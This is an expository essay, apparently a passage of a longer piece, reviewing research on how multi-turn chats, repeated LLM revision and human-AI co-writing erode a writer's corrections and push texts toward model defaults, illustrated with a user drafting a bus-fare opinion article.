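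Ordinary chats keep the whole conversation available to the model, which should help it follow earlier instructions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use instructions that arrive over several turns. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, across six kinds of task including code, arithmetic and summaries. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

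Models scored an average of 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. They kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came as a list in a single message, so the splitting itself did not cause the drop. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations.

The answers mainly became less consistent. The researchers ran each instruction ten times and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). The good runs were only 16% worse than with a complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. This reduces the user's control, because the same information can lead to a good answer or a poor one by chance, whatever the user wanted.

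Laban and colleagues found that models tend to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. The models also give more weight to the first and last turns than to those in between, where a user's corrections usually are.

Restating the instructions at the end of a conversation helped less than starting a new one with them. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 on four of the tasks when its instructions were spread over several turns. The average rose to 76.6 when the simulated user ended the conversation by restating everything, and to 90.9 when the same information opened a new conversation. The model had all the instructions in the last two cases, but the restated one also contained its earlier attempts. The researchers therefore suggest asking the model to list all the instructions so far and pasting that list into a new chat. Carol would have to check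 the list and paste in any sentences she wanted to keep, because the new chat would produce a new draft.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do these tasks but fail because they misread what the user intends. The high scores in fresh conversations fit this explanation. Their method for correcting this misreading substantially reduced the drop in performance across a range of models. The explanation makes the problem look more fixable, but knowing the cause doesn't help a user whose correction has been lost.

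It is uncertain how far these results apply to an opinion article, because the tasks had checkable answers and the simulated users supplied missing details but never changed their minds. The researchers found no drop in a translation task, where each new turn added sentences that the model could translate separately. Carol's new opening is a bit like that, since the model can replace it without changing the rest, but a new demand affects the headline, the argument and the ending.

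Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Laban expects larger losses when users change their minds partway through, and the *TurnFlow* results on shifting goals are consistent with this. Scale Labs, which runs the long-conversation benchmark MultiChallenge, still lists reliable editing of successive versions as an open problem.

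### Damage to the rest of the text

Rewriting can damage a document even when the model has no long conversation in its context. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order, which should reproduce the original ledger. The test covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes and fiction to code. The model made each edit in a new session, with the current documents and some irrelevant files as context.

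The researchers wrote software to compare the content of each document before and after. For a recipe, it checks the ingredients, quantities and steps, so reordering the ingredients costs nothing but turning 200 grams of butter into 800 does. They ran ten such pairs of edits in a row on 19 models. These were the three best, with 100 meaning that everything survived:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
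|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Most of the damage was sudden, although the averages suggest a steady decline. About 80% of it came from pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, while other rounds were nearly perfect. Such a drop occurred at least once in 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. A user who finds the first few versions flawless therefore can't assume that the next one will be. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly changed it, which is harder to notice when reading.

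Carol's article is a much easier case than most of these. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after twenty edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens, and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Her 500-word article is shorter than either, and changing its tone is a smaller job than splitting up a ledger. But models did worse in natural-language areas such as recipes and fiction than in Python, where most of them lost almost nothing.

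Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps, and says commercial products can reduce the damage with automatic checks and specialized tools. When the researchers gave four models basic tools for running code and editing files, scores got slightly worse, but they had not optimized that setup. Scores after twenty edits have risen quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Models released since then probably lose less, but they would have to be tested to show how much.

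### A correction that disappears

Suppose Carol had noticed the pilot in the first draft. At turn two she tells the model she wants fares abolished on every route next year, paid for by parking charges, and the new version ends with exactly that demand. At turn three she asks for an opening about her years as a driver. At turn four she asks for plainer language and 500 words, and the model rewrites the whole article. It now ends: "The council should start making buses free next year, beginning with the busiest routes. Parking charges could help pay for it."

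Carol reads this version on its own and likes it. It has free buses, next year and parking charges, so it looks like her demand in plainer words. To see what happened, she has to put the versions side by side:

| What Carol decided | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which routes | Every route | Every route | Busiest routes first |
| When | Abolished next year | Abolished next year | Starting next year |
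| Who pays | Parking charges | Parking charges | Parking charges "could help" |
| Opening | Single mother | Her years as a driver | Her years as a driver |

Version 4 keeps her request from turn three but drops her correction from turn two. Software that highlights every changed word would have helped little, because she had asked for plainer language throughout and nearly the whole article would be highlighted. She can more easily list the decisions she cares about and find the sentence for each one in every version. She also has to compare version 4 with version 2, which has the demand she wanted. Compared with the first draft, version 4 looks like a success, because starting with the busiest routes is closer to abolition than a three-route pilot.

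The check is worth making even after requests unrelated to the demand, because a model asked to fix only the grammar can change what a text argues. If Carol asks the model to restore her demand, it may rewrite the whole article again, and she'll have to go through the list again. She can avoid this by pasting in the sentence from version 2 herself after her last request.

Comparing versions works here because Carol made a decision that the model could then undo. In the original conversation, she never objected to the pilot, so the routes row would contain "three routes" in all five versions, and the comparison would show nothing wrong.

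## Whether repeated revision pulls a text toward the model's defaults

Carol's pilot was in the first draft, but later turns might add more of the model's habits. Even a writer who brings her own text could then end up with something close to what the model would have written. People who believe this often point out that a text stops changing after a few rounds of revision, but it may stop simply because the model finds nothing left to fix. Only different texts becoming more alike would show a pull toward the model's defaults, though researchers use the word "convergence" for both.

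### Fixed points

Suppose someone pastes a text into a chat, asks the model to improve it, pastes the result into a new chat and asks again. Write $R(V)$ for the version that the model returns when it receives version $V$. A fixed point is a text that comes back unchanged:

$$R(V) = V.$$

A spelling checker leaves every correctly spelled text unchanged, so it has countless fixed points. If two writers disagree about bus fares, correcting the spelling in their articles doesn't change either position. A program that replaced every text with the same polite letter would have only one fixed point, the letter itself. A language model could behave like either program or fall somewhere in between.

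Suppose Carol's own draft scores 2 on some scale of formality and a lawyer's draft scores 18. Two imaginary models each revise both drafts three times:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Carol's draft | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Model A, lawyer's draft | 18 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Model B, Carol's draft | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Model B, lawyer's draft | 18 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 |

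The changes are 4, 2 and 1 in every row, so a researcher who compared only consecutive versions could not tell the models apart. But model A shrinks the gap between the drafts from 16 to 2, while model B leaves it at 16. Model B also moves both drafts in the same direction, so movement in the same direction doesn't prove that texts are converging. To show convergence, a researcher has to compare different writers' texts and find that they get closer together. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses the term "attractor" for a form that many different starting texts approach.

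### Ten rounds of polishing

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts ten times each. The abstracts came from papers at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. In every round the model received the paper's title, the current version of the abstract and the same instructions. No human edited the abstracts between rounds.

The researchers measured each change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next. They divided it by the length of the longer version:

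$$\Delta_t = \frac{\text{edits needed to turn version } t \text{ into version } t+1}{\text{characters in the longer of the two}}.$$

Turning "free bus" into "free buses" takes two insertions, and the longer phrase has ten characters, so $\Delta = 0.2$.

They ran the experiment at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output. At the default setting, it sometimes picks a less probable token.

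At temperature zero, the first revision changed about 6% of an abstract's characters on average, and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract came back exactly unchanged at some point, after 2.6 rounds on average. (Four of the 50 still changed in the last round, probably because the provider's computers don't repeat a calculation perfectly.) At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 came back unchanged at least once, and the average change closely followed the curve

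$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070,$$

where $t=0$ is the first revision. The first term shrinks by about 60% each round, and the second is a small amount of rewording that never stops. The curve gives a change of 6.6% in the first round, 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third, and levels off at 0.7%.

This is good evidence that the abstracts stopped changing, or nearly did. Wu and colleagues describe the end state as an equilibrium that the model prefers. But they did not measure the distance between different abstracts, so their data can't show whether the abstracts moved toward a common form. The edits were also small. The changes on the curve add up to about 0.17 over ten rounds, so the average abstract ended at most about a sixth of its length away from the original. Abstracts of unrelated papers start much further apart than that, so they cannot have become the same text,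 although their styles may have grown more alike.

The instructions to preserve every claim, avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and leave already optimal sentences alone probably explain part of the stability. If a model obeys them, repeated revision of almost any competent abstract will settle on a text close to the original. A text can keep changing under vaguer instructions. When Javaji and colleagues used a script to repeatedly tell Claude to make its ideas better, the ideas were still changing at the twelfth turn.

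A writer may also want the text to settle down. The researchers had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, the first revision and the tenth version of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth version every time. The average score it gave for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 5 out of 5, and it found no loss of technical accuracy. Ten abstracts is a small sample, and a model judge may favor the same style as the model that did the revising. The researchers also didn't ask the people who wrote the abstracts which version they would have submitted.

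### Paraphrases that alternate

A model that follows a request to paraphrase a text has to change it. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The wording mostly alternated between two forms instead of moving steadily further from the original. In one example, GPT-4o-mini's seventh and ninth versions describe the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as "a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating the minority, while the eighth describes it as "a protection to stop" the majority from overpowering the minority.

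The researchers measured this two-round cycle by taking the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, and subtracting it from one. A perfect cycle would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The pattern also appeared when models polished paragraphs or translated them back and forth, and it persisted when the researchers switched between four models at random.

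Small edits did little to break the cycle. In one test, the researchers changed 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while moving words around lowered it to 0.62. These edits were random, so they don't show what a writer could do with deliberate changes, but they suggest that replacing a few words has little lasting effect.

After all these rounds, the filibuster sentence was still about the filibuster and made the same point. Each text therefore had its own cycle, close to where it started. But the paraphrases became increasingly predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds, even when other models had written them, which hints that the models favour similar phrasing.

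### Pictures that end up alike

Loops between text and images provide much stronger evidence that different starting points lead to similar results. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had an image generator draw a picture from a prompt, a second model describe the picture, and the generator draw a new one from the description. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different prompts, at seven temperatures.

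One run began with a prime minister trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal. The images changed from a politician to people reading in a library, and finally to a luxurious red room. Across all 700 runs, the final images fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The number of groups depends on the grouping method, but the same subjects recur far more than one would expect from such varied prompts. Other combinations of models also ended in clusters of similar images.

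In these loops, small changes between rounds added up to a large change from the original prompt. After about 20 rounds, the cosine distance between consecutive descriptions had levelled off at between 0.13 and 0.22, while the distance from the original prompt eventually reached 0.85 or more. A researcher who compared only consecutive versions could easily miss this. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found high similarity between consecutive rounds of a similar loop, took it as a sign of rapid convergence, and used a single round in its main experiments. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, Hintze's images sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif after several hundred rounds, so even a long stable period may not last.

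The pictures probably drifted so much further than the abstracts because each round lost information. A picture of a man at a desk can't show that he is negotiating a peace deal. The next description can't restore that detail, and the models add something common instead. A model that revises an article receives every word of the previous version, so Carol's loop is much more like the experiment with abstracts.

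### What a long chain reveals about the learner

A mathematical result from research on language evolution explains how a chain can forget its starting point. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous person's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. A learner sees data $d$ and considers hypotheses $h$ about the language that produced them. Each hypothesis has a prior probability $P(h)$, which is high if the learner would adopt it on little evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data:

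$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and uses it to produce new data. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis $h$ approaches $P(h)$, whatever data the chain started with.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose that at some point the learners' hypotheses follow the prior. The data they produce then follow $P(d)$, and the next learner holds a hypothesis $h'$ with probability

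$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = P(h').$$

The prior thus carries over unchanged from one learner to the next, and by a standard theorem, such chains approach this distribution from any starting point. Intuitively, the original data enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every step. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes the outcome as learners eventually hearing only what they already know.

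If the learner is a language model and the data are an article, the prior roughly corresponds to the model's defaults. Suppose that each rewrite has a 20% chance of turning a demand for abolition into a call for a pilot, and a 5% chance of doing the reverse. In the long run, the share of articles that call for a pilot is

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.05} = 80\%,$$

whatever they called for at first. After five rewrites the start still matters. An article that began with abolition has a 61% chance of calling for a pilot, compared with 85% for one that began with a pilot. If both kinds of change were a hundred times rarer, the long-run share would still be 80%, but only about 1% of the articles that began with abolition would call for a pilot after five rewrites. A pull that wins eventually may thus make no practical difference over the length of a real conversation.

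The theorem requires that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If rewriting never changed an article's demand, the final demand would always be the one it started with. The theorem also requires that the chain not cycle with a fixed period. If every rewrite switched the demand, the result would depend on whether the number of rounds was odd or even, much as it did with Wang and colleagues' paraphrases.

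All learners must also have the same prior, see only the latest output and choose hypotheses in proportion to their probability. If they always choose the most probable hypothesis, the result also depends on how much data each learner passes on. Pasting each version into a new chat comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. In an ordinary chat, the model can still see the first draft and all the user's requests.

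Experiments with people support the prediction. *Iterated Learning* (2007) tested it with chains of people who learned how one quantity depends on another. Within one to four generations, they settled on a rule in which one quantity rises in a straight line with the other, whatever relationship the chain had started with, according to the summary in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, but still uses such chains to find out what models assume by default. Later work found similar behaviour in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule, so the theorem is a reasonable guide to the direction of the pull but not to its speed.

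The main difference between a refinement loop and these chains is that the user keeps adding information. Perfors and Navarro (2011) studied a similar case in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*. They had people learn made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and shade, then name the squares for the next person. In some chains the squares formed clear groups of large and small, and after 20 people the words mostly distinguished sizes. In others the groups were dark and light, and the words mostly distinguished shades. There were only two chains of each type, but the result fits their mathematical analysis, in which a chain settles on a mixture of the learners' prior and what they see of the world at each step. A user who restates what she wants at every turn influences the text much as the squares influenced the words.

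### One revision of a human text

Models' shared habits can show up after a single revision. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 opinion essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each draft, and the students revised their own work. The researchers then gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. The students' revisions show roughly how each essay would have changed without a model.

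The researchers plotted the essays' embeddings before and after revision. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions. Revisions by all three models moved them further, in a common direction, into an area of the plot where no human essay lay. Such a plot shows the dimensions along which texts differ most, so it tends to emphasize whatever separates model text from human text. But the pattern held with different embedding methods.

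The models also replaced more of the students' words than the students did in their own revisions. The researchers measured the change in word frequencies with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude-haiku, which changed the meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when given a general request to revise. Many of gpt-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

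Some of the changes affected the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude-haiku, which was supposed to fix the grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new version still says that America is not ready, but the reason now points the other way. (A randomized experiment in the same paper found more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on a model.)

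The average divergences of 0.57 to 0.62 for "minimal edits" came from a prompt to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which few people would call a request for minimal edits. When the models were asked only to revise for grammar, without the expert's comments, the essays' embeddings moved by 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, the shift was 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini, probably because many of the comments were about content. A narrow request therefore greatly limits the average change, though it doesn't prevent an occasional reversal like the one above.

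Under model B, texts can move in the same direction without getting closer together. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen tested more directly whether they get closer, by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. On average, all three changed 13 features of style in the same direction. When given a general request to improve the stories, they used 31% fewer contractions, 67% more commas and over four times as many dashes. Contractions became much rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections that were already fairly formal, so the two groups moved toward a similar rate, as the drafts did under model A.

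The styles also became harder to tell apart. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style alone. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. The overall spread of styles shrank less, by 9% in Claude's case. The rewrites mostly kept the stories' content. The average cosine similarity between an original and its rewrite was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, although this measure could easily miss a change in a proposal from abolition to a pilot.

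Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by 32%. This did more to limit what the models tend to add, such as emotional words, than to preserve what they tend to remove, such as "I" and "my". Van Nuenen's study and the one by Abdulhai and colleagues each tested only one revision, so they don't show whether a second or third would bring the texts closer still.

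### How hard the user has to push

A simple model shows what a steady pull would mean for a user. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Let $x_t$ be the distance between the text and the model's default after turn $t$. In every turn, the model closes 30% of the distance, and the user then pushes the text back by an amount $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.7\,x_t + u.$$

Suppose Carol starts with her own text, 10 units from the default, and wants to keep it there. Here is where it would be after each of five turns:

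| Push per turn | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If Carol doesn't push, five turns remove 83% of the text's distance from the default. To hold the text at 10, she has to push by 3 every turn, since the model closes 30% of 10 each time. If she pushes by 1 every turn, the text eventually settles at $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$, between what she wants and the default. Most of the effect of a single push of 3 in the first turn is gone by the fifth, when the text is at 2.4 instead of 1.7.

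A standing instruction to preserve her voice might weaken the pull. If it cut the rate from 30% to 20%, the text would be at 3.3 after five turns with no further effort from her, so she would still have lost two-thirds of the distance.

The illustration assumes that all texts have the same default and that the pull never weakens. Neither seems true of the abstracts, which settled close to where they started and would have needed little correction to stay there. The 60% rate at which Wu and colleagues' edits shrank measures how quickly the changes died out, not how close the abstracts came to a common form, so it isn't an estimate of the pull. The assumptions are more plausible for style, where van Nuenen found movement toward a common level. The pull would probably also be stronger on some features of a text than on others, so Carol might lose her contractions in one turn and keep her demand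 through all five.

Pushing a text away from the model's defaults also takes more effort than you would expect from the numbers, because the user has to notice what the model changed. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that after people edited a model's text by hand, its style was still closer to the model's than to their own.

The timing of the user's pushes also matters. Holding the text at 10 for five turns takes five pushes of 3, or 15 units in all. If Carol instead lets it drift to 1.7 and restores it by hand after the last turn, she needs one push of 8.3, and no later revision can undo it. She needs a copy of her original to do this, because the fifth version may contain little of her own wording.

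## Which part of the work the human does

Someone who edits the text after the model's last revision can undo in one step changes that several earlier requests failed to prevent. The number of turns a user takes may therefore be a poor measure of her influence. Carol spent four of her five turns commenting on the model's drafts, but she could have put the same effort into writing the plan, writing the draft or revising the last version herself. In experiments where people did only one of these jobs, some jobs changed the final text much more than others.

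### One human job at a time

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced short stories in chains of six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. Each contributor received the writing prompt, the work from the stage before, and an instruction to make the story as creative as possible. In one group of chains, people did everything, with a different person at each stage. In another, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did everything. In the other four groups, people did one job and the model did the rest.

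The researchers used four prompts and planned six chains per prompt in each group. 333 people contributed, and 427 stories remained after the researchers excluded those with suspected AI use or copying, counting each chain's draft and two revisions separately.

To see how much difference the people made, Li and colleagues measured how varied the stories were. They compared each story's embedding $e_i$ with those of the other stories in the same group that answered the same prompt and had reached the same stage. With $n$ such stories, the diversity of story $i$ is

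$$D_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

A story's diversity is one minus its average similarity to the other stories. If stories A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.7, then A's average similarity is 0.85 and its diversity is 0.15. B scores 0.20 and C 0.25, so the average diversity is 0.20. In the experiment, stories from all-human chains averaged 0.53 and stories from all-AI chains 0.19. Two of the all-AI chains independently produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

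These were the results for the final versions when people did only one job:

| What people did | Human contributions per story | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 2 | 0.214 |
| Drafted | 1 | 0.278 |
| Planned | 1 | 0.358 |
| Revised | 2 | 0.401 |

(One sentence in the paper attributes the 0.401 to "Human Review", but it goes on to give Human Review the lowest figure, so it must mean Human Revise.)

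A single human plan made stories much more varied than all-AI stories. Stories with human reviewers were not reliably more varied, even though reviewers contributed twice to every story, so the number of human turns does not explain the difference. The gap between planners and revisers was not quite statistically significant, and all four groups produced much less varied stories than the all-human chains.

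Earlier versions of the stories help explain why planning did better than drafting. The first drafts were about equally varied in the two groups, but the model's two revisions then reduced diversity by 0.04 for the planners' stories and by 0.076 for the drafters'. Li and colleagues observed that the model kept most of the story elements in a human plan while changing the wording. People who wrote the draft had to work from the model's plan, so their contribution was probably more in the wording, which the model then rewrote.

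No model changed the story after the revisers did, so the design can't separate the effect of revising from the advantage of going last. Having the model revise once more after the human would separate them, and the drafters' results suggest that some of the revisers' effect would then disappear.

Human influence might also have lowered the quality of the stories. Another 227 people, who did not know how the stories were written, rated them for creativity from 1 to 7. All-AI stories averaged 5.10 and all-human ones 4.35. When a human did only one job, the average for the final versions ranged from 4.54 with human revisers to 5.33 with human reviewers. Li and colleagues conclude that human revisers made the stories more diverse but less creative, and they recommend having humans do the planning as the best compromise. But the differences in creativity between these four groups were not significant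 once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, so the evidence for a loss of creativity is weak.

### Why comments changed so little

A reviewer can only ask for changes to the story. Li and colleagues report that the revisers mostly took little of the advice, but they did not count how many comments the model acted on in these chains, so the evidence is indirect.

One analysis examined what writers and revisers did to each element of a story in the all-human and all-AI chains. Paraphrasing made up 44% of the model's operations, and elaboration another 10%. People removed elements (14%) or changed their role (8%) more often than the model did. One human reviser replaced an ending in which a character apparently falls from a cliff with one in which another character catches her. A model that usually keeps every element and rewords it may make only a mild change even when a comment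 asks for a radical one.

The reviewers may also have gotten what they asked for. They were reading similar drafts, and many of them may have asked for similar things, such as more detail about the main character. If the model followed all of these comments, the stories would still be alike. Researchers could test this by giving the same draft to reviewers who want opposite things and checking whether the revisions differ. Javaji and colleagues' scripted requests for novelty and practicality had different effects, so comments can work if they specify a direction.

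The reviewers rated their own creative contribution no lower than people in the other jobs rated theirs, although they enjoyed the work less than the drafters did. Everyone filled in the questionnaire right after handing in their own part, so the reviewers couldn't know what would happen to their comments. Their ratings therefore don't show that people can feel in control of a text without having real control. Chatbot users see the next version and can check what happened to their comments.

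### Diversity as a stand-in for influence

Participants in Li and colleagues' study had no fixed goal, so the researchers could not check whether anyone got the story they wanted. The diversity of the stories shows that who took part affected the results, but control also requires the results to differ in the way each person intends.

In one of the all-human chains, the draft was about a young man sleeping on a bench, which had little to do with the prompt. The next reviser turned the scene into an AI waking to its first stream of consciousness, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. The chain produced an unusual story, but whoever invented the young man had lost control of it. Writers can also keep control and produce similar texts. If 24 people in Carol's position each planned an article demanding abolition next year, and each got one, they would all have controlled the demand,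 but their articles might score close to zero for diversity.

The chains also differ from a chat because they had a different person at each stage. Carol could write a plan, comment on the draft and check whether it still followed the plan, but the planners in Li and colleagues' study never saw the story. The stories were short, the writers and raters were not experts, and the model ran with a low randomness setting. When the researchers raised that setting, the all-AI stories became more varied, but they were still less varied than the human ones.

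The age of the model probably affects the result for reviewers more than the other results. Newer models follow explicit constraints well, and a model that acted on more of the reviewers' comments would give them more influence. The advantage of editing last doesn't depend on the model.

### What translators left in place

If going last is so effective, a user could let the model write a draft without guidance and then correct it. Since long before chatbots, translators have corrected machine translations by hand, which is called post-editing, because it is faster than translating from scratch and produces no more errors.

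*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with raw machine output and with translations people made from scratch. The texts were news and subtitles in five language combinations. One measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The bus and the tram" has five words, four of them different, so it scores 0.8. Post-edited texts scored 1% to 5% lower than human translations, and raw machine output scored 3% to 11% lower. The post-edited text fell between the other two in all six comparisons, although one of its differences from the human translation was not significant. Post-edited texts also followed the source language's typical order of nouns, verbs and other word classes more closely than human translations did.

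Toral's explanation is that seeing the machine's solution primes the translator, who adds some variety but is less likely to think of the solutions they would have found without it.

The two studies' results are more alike than they seem. Li and colleagues' revisers also fell short of the all-human chains, so in both cases the person who went last produced something between machine and human work. But the revisers changed the stories drastically, and the translators apparently changed much less. One reason is that a translator has to keep the meaning of the source text and can't, for example, have somebody catch the character at the cliff.

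The instructions also differed. Li and colleagues asked revisers to add their own creativity, while the translators in two of Toral's three datasets did only light editing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in vocabulary was just as large in the third dataset, where the translators edited fully. The third dataset also makes the fairest comparison, because some of the human translators in one of the others may not have been professionals, and those in the remaining one worked from Czech instead of the language the machine translated from.

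The measures also differ because Toral counted words and word classes, while Li and colleagues used embeddings that reflect mainly content. Someone who replaced the model's plot but kept most of its phrasing would look influential by Li and colleagues' measure and much less so by Toral's.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, a recent study of personal writing, 81 people supplied details for texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, received a draft from an OpenAI model and edited it to sound like themselves. For example, they changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". The edits moved each text toward that person's own style, not just toward human writing in general. But the edited texts resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled the same person's unassisted writing.

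The participants thought the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 would choose to work this way again. They may have missed traces of the model, or the measure may have picked up features they didn't care about. The measure may also have understated their success, since each person's unassisted samples came from different writing tasks. For Carol, a leftover pilot would matter more than leftover phrasing, and she could remove it in seconds if she noticed it.

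### A reason to edit

How much the last editor changes the text also depends on what she stands to gain. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, randomly varied writers' incentives in two experiments. In one, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini as they liked, and half wrote alone. Within each half, some people could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

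Most people with access to the model asked it for at least one complete draft, but few submitted one unchanged. The model's first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts were, averaged over several embedding measures.

Jo and Raghavan measured how much of the model's text people kept by counting sequences of tokens in the final text that the model had produced first, excluding any that the user had already typed in the prompt. By this count, the median participant's pitch was 87% model text when the bonus was for quality and 67% when it was for originality. The pitches written for originality were also more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The people who wrote them put hardly any more effort into their prompts, which suggests that the variety came from their edits.

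In the story experiment, people with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, but their stories were not reliably more varied. Those who kept little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as the ones people wrote alone, even though they averaged nearly three prompts each. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose how much to keep, and those who kept little may have had stronger ideas to begin with. Still, both experiments suggest that editing by hand had more effect than prompting. Experience with AI didn't help either, and the more experienced participants kept more of the model's text.

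Translators may leave so much of the machine's text in place partly to save time. Clients use post-editing mainly because it is fast, and a translator who replaced all of the machine's acceptable wording with her own would lose that speed.

### Drafting first

A writer who drafts before the model does cannot be primed by its draft. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had some participants write a draft for the model to finish and others finish a draft by the model. Participants wrote stories of three to five sentences or proposed explanations for odd events, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. The researchers collected 50 answers for each of eight tasks in each arrangement.

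Answers that began with a human draft got higher quality ratings but took about as long as answers people wrote alone. Finishing the model's draft saved time. With both arrangements, answers varied more than if people had copied from the model, but less than when people worked alone.

Neither order gives the writer both advantages. If she drafts first and the model finishes, her text goes through the kind of revision that removed much of the effect that Li and colleagues' drafters had. If the model drafts first, she has the last word but starts from its solution. To get both, she could write the draft, ask the model for a revision and copy only the changes she likes into her own version. Neither experiment tested this, and it would probably take up most of the time saved.

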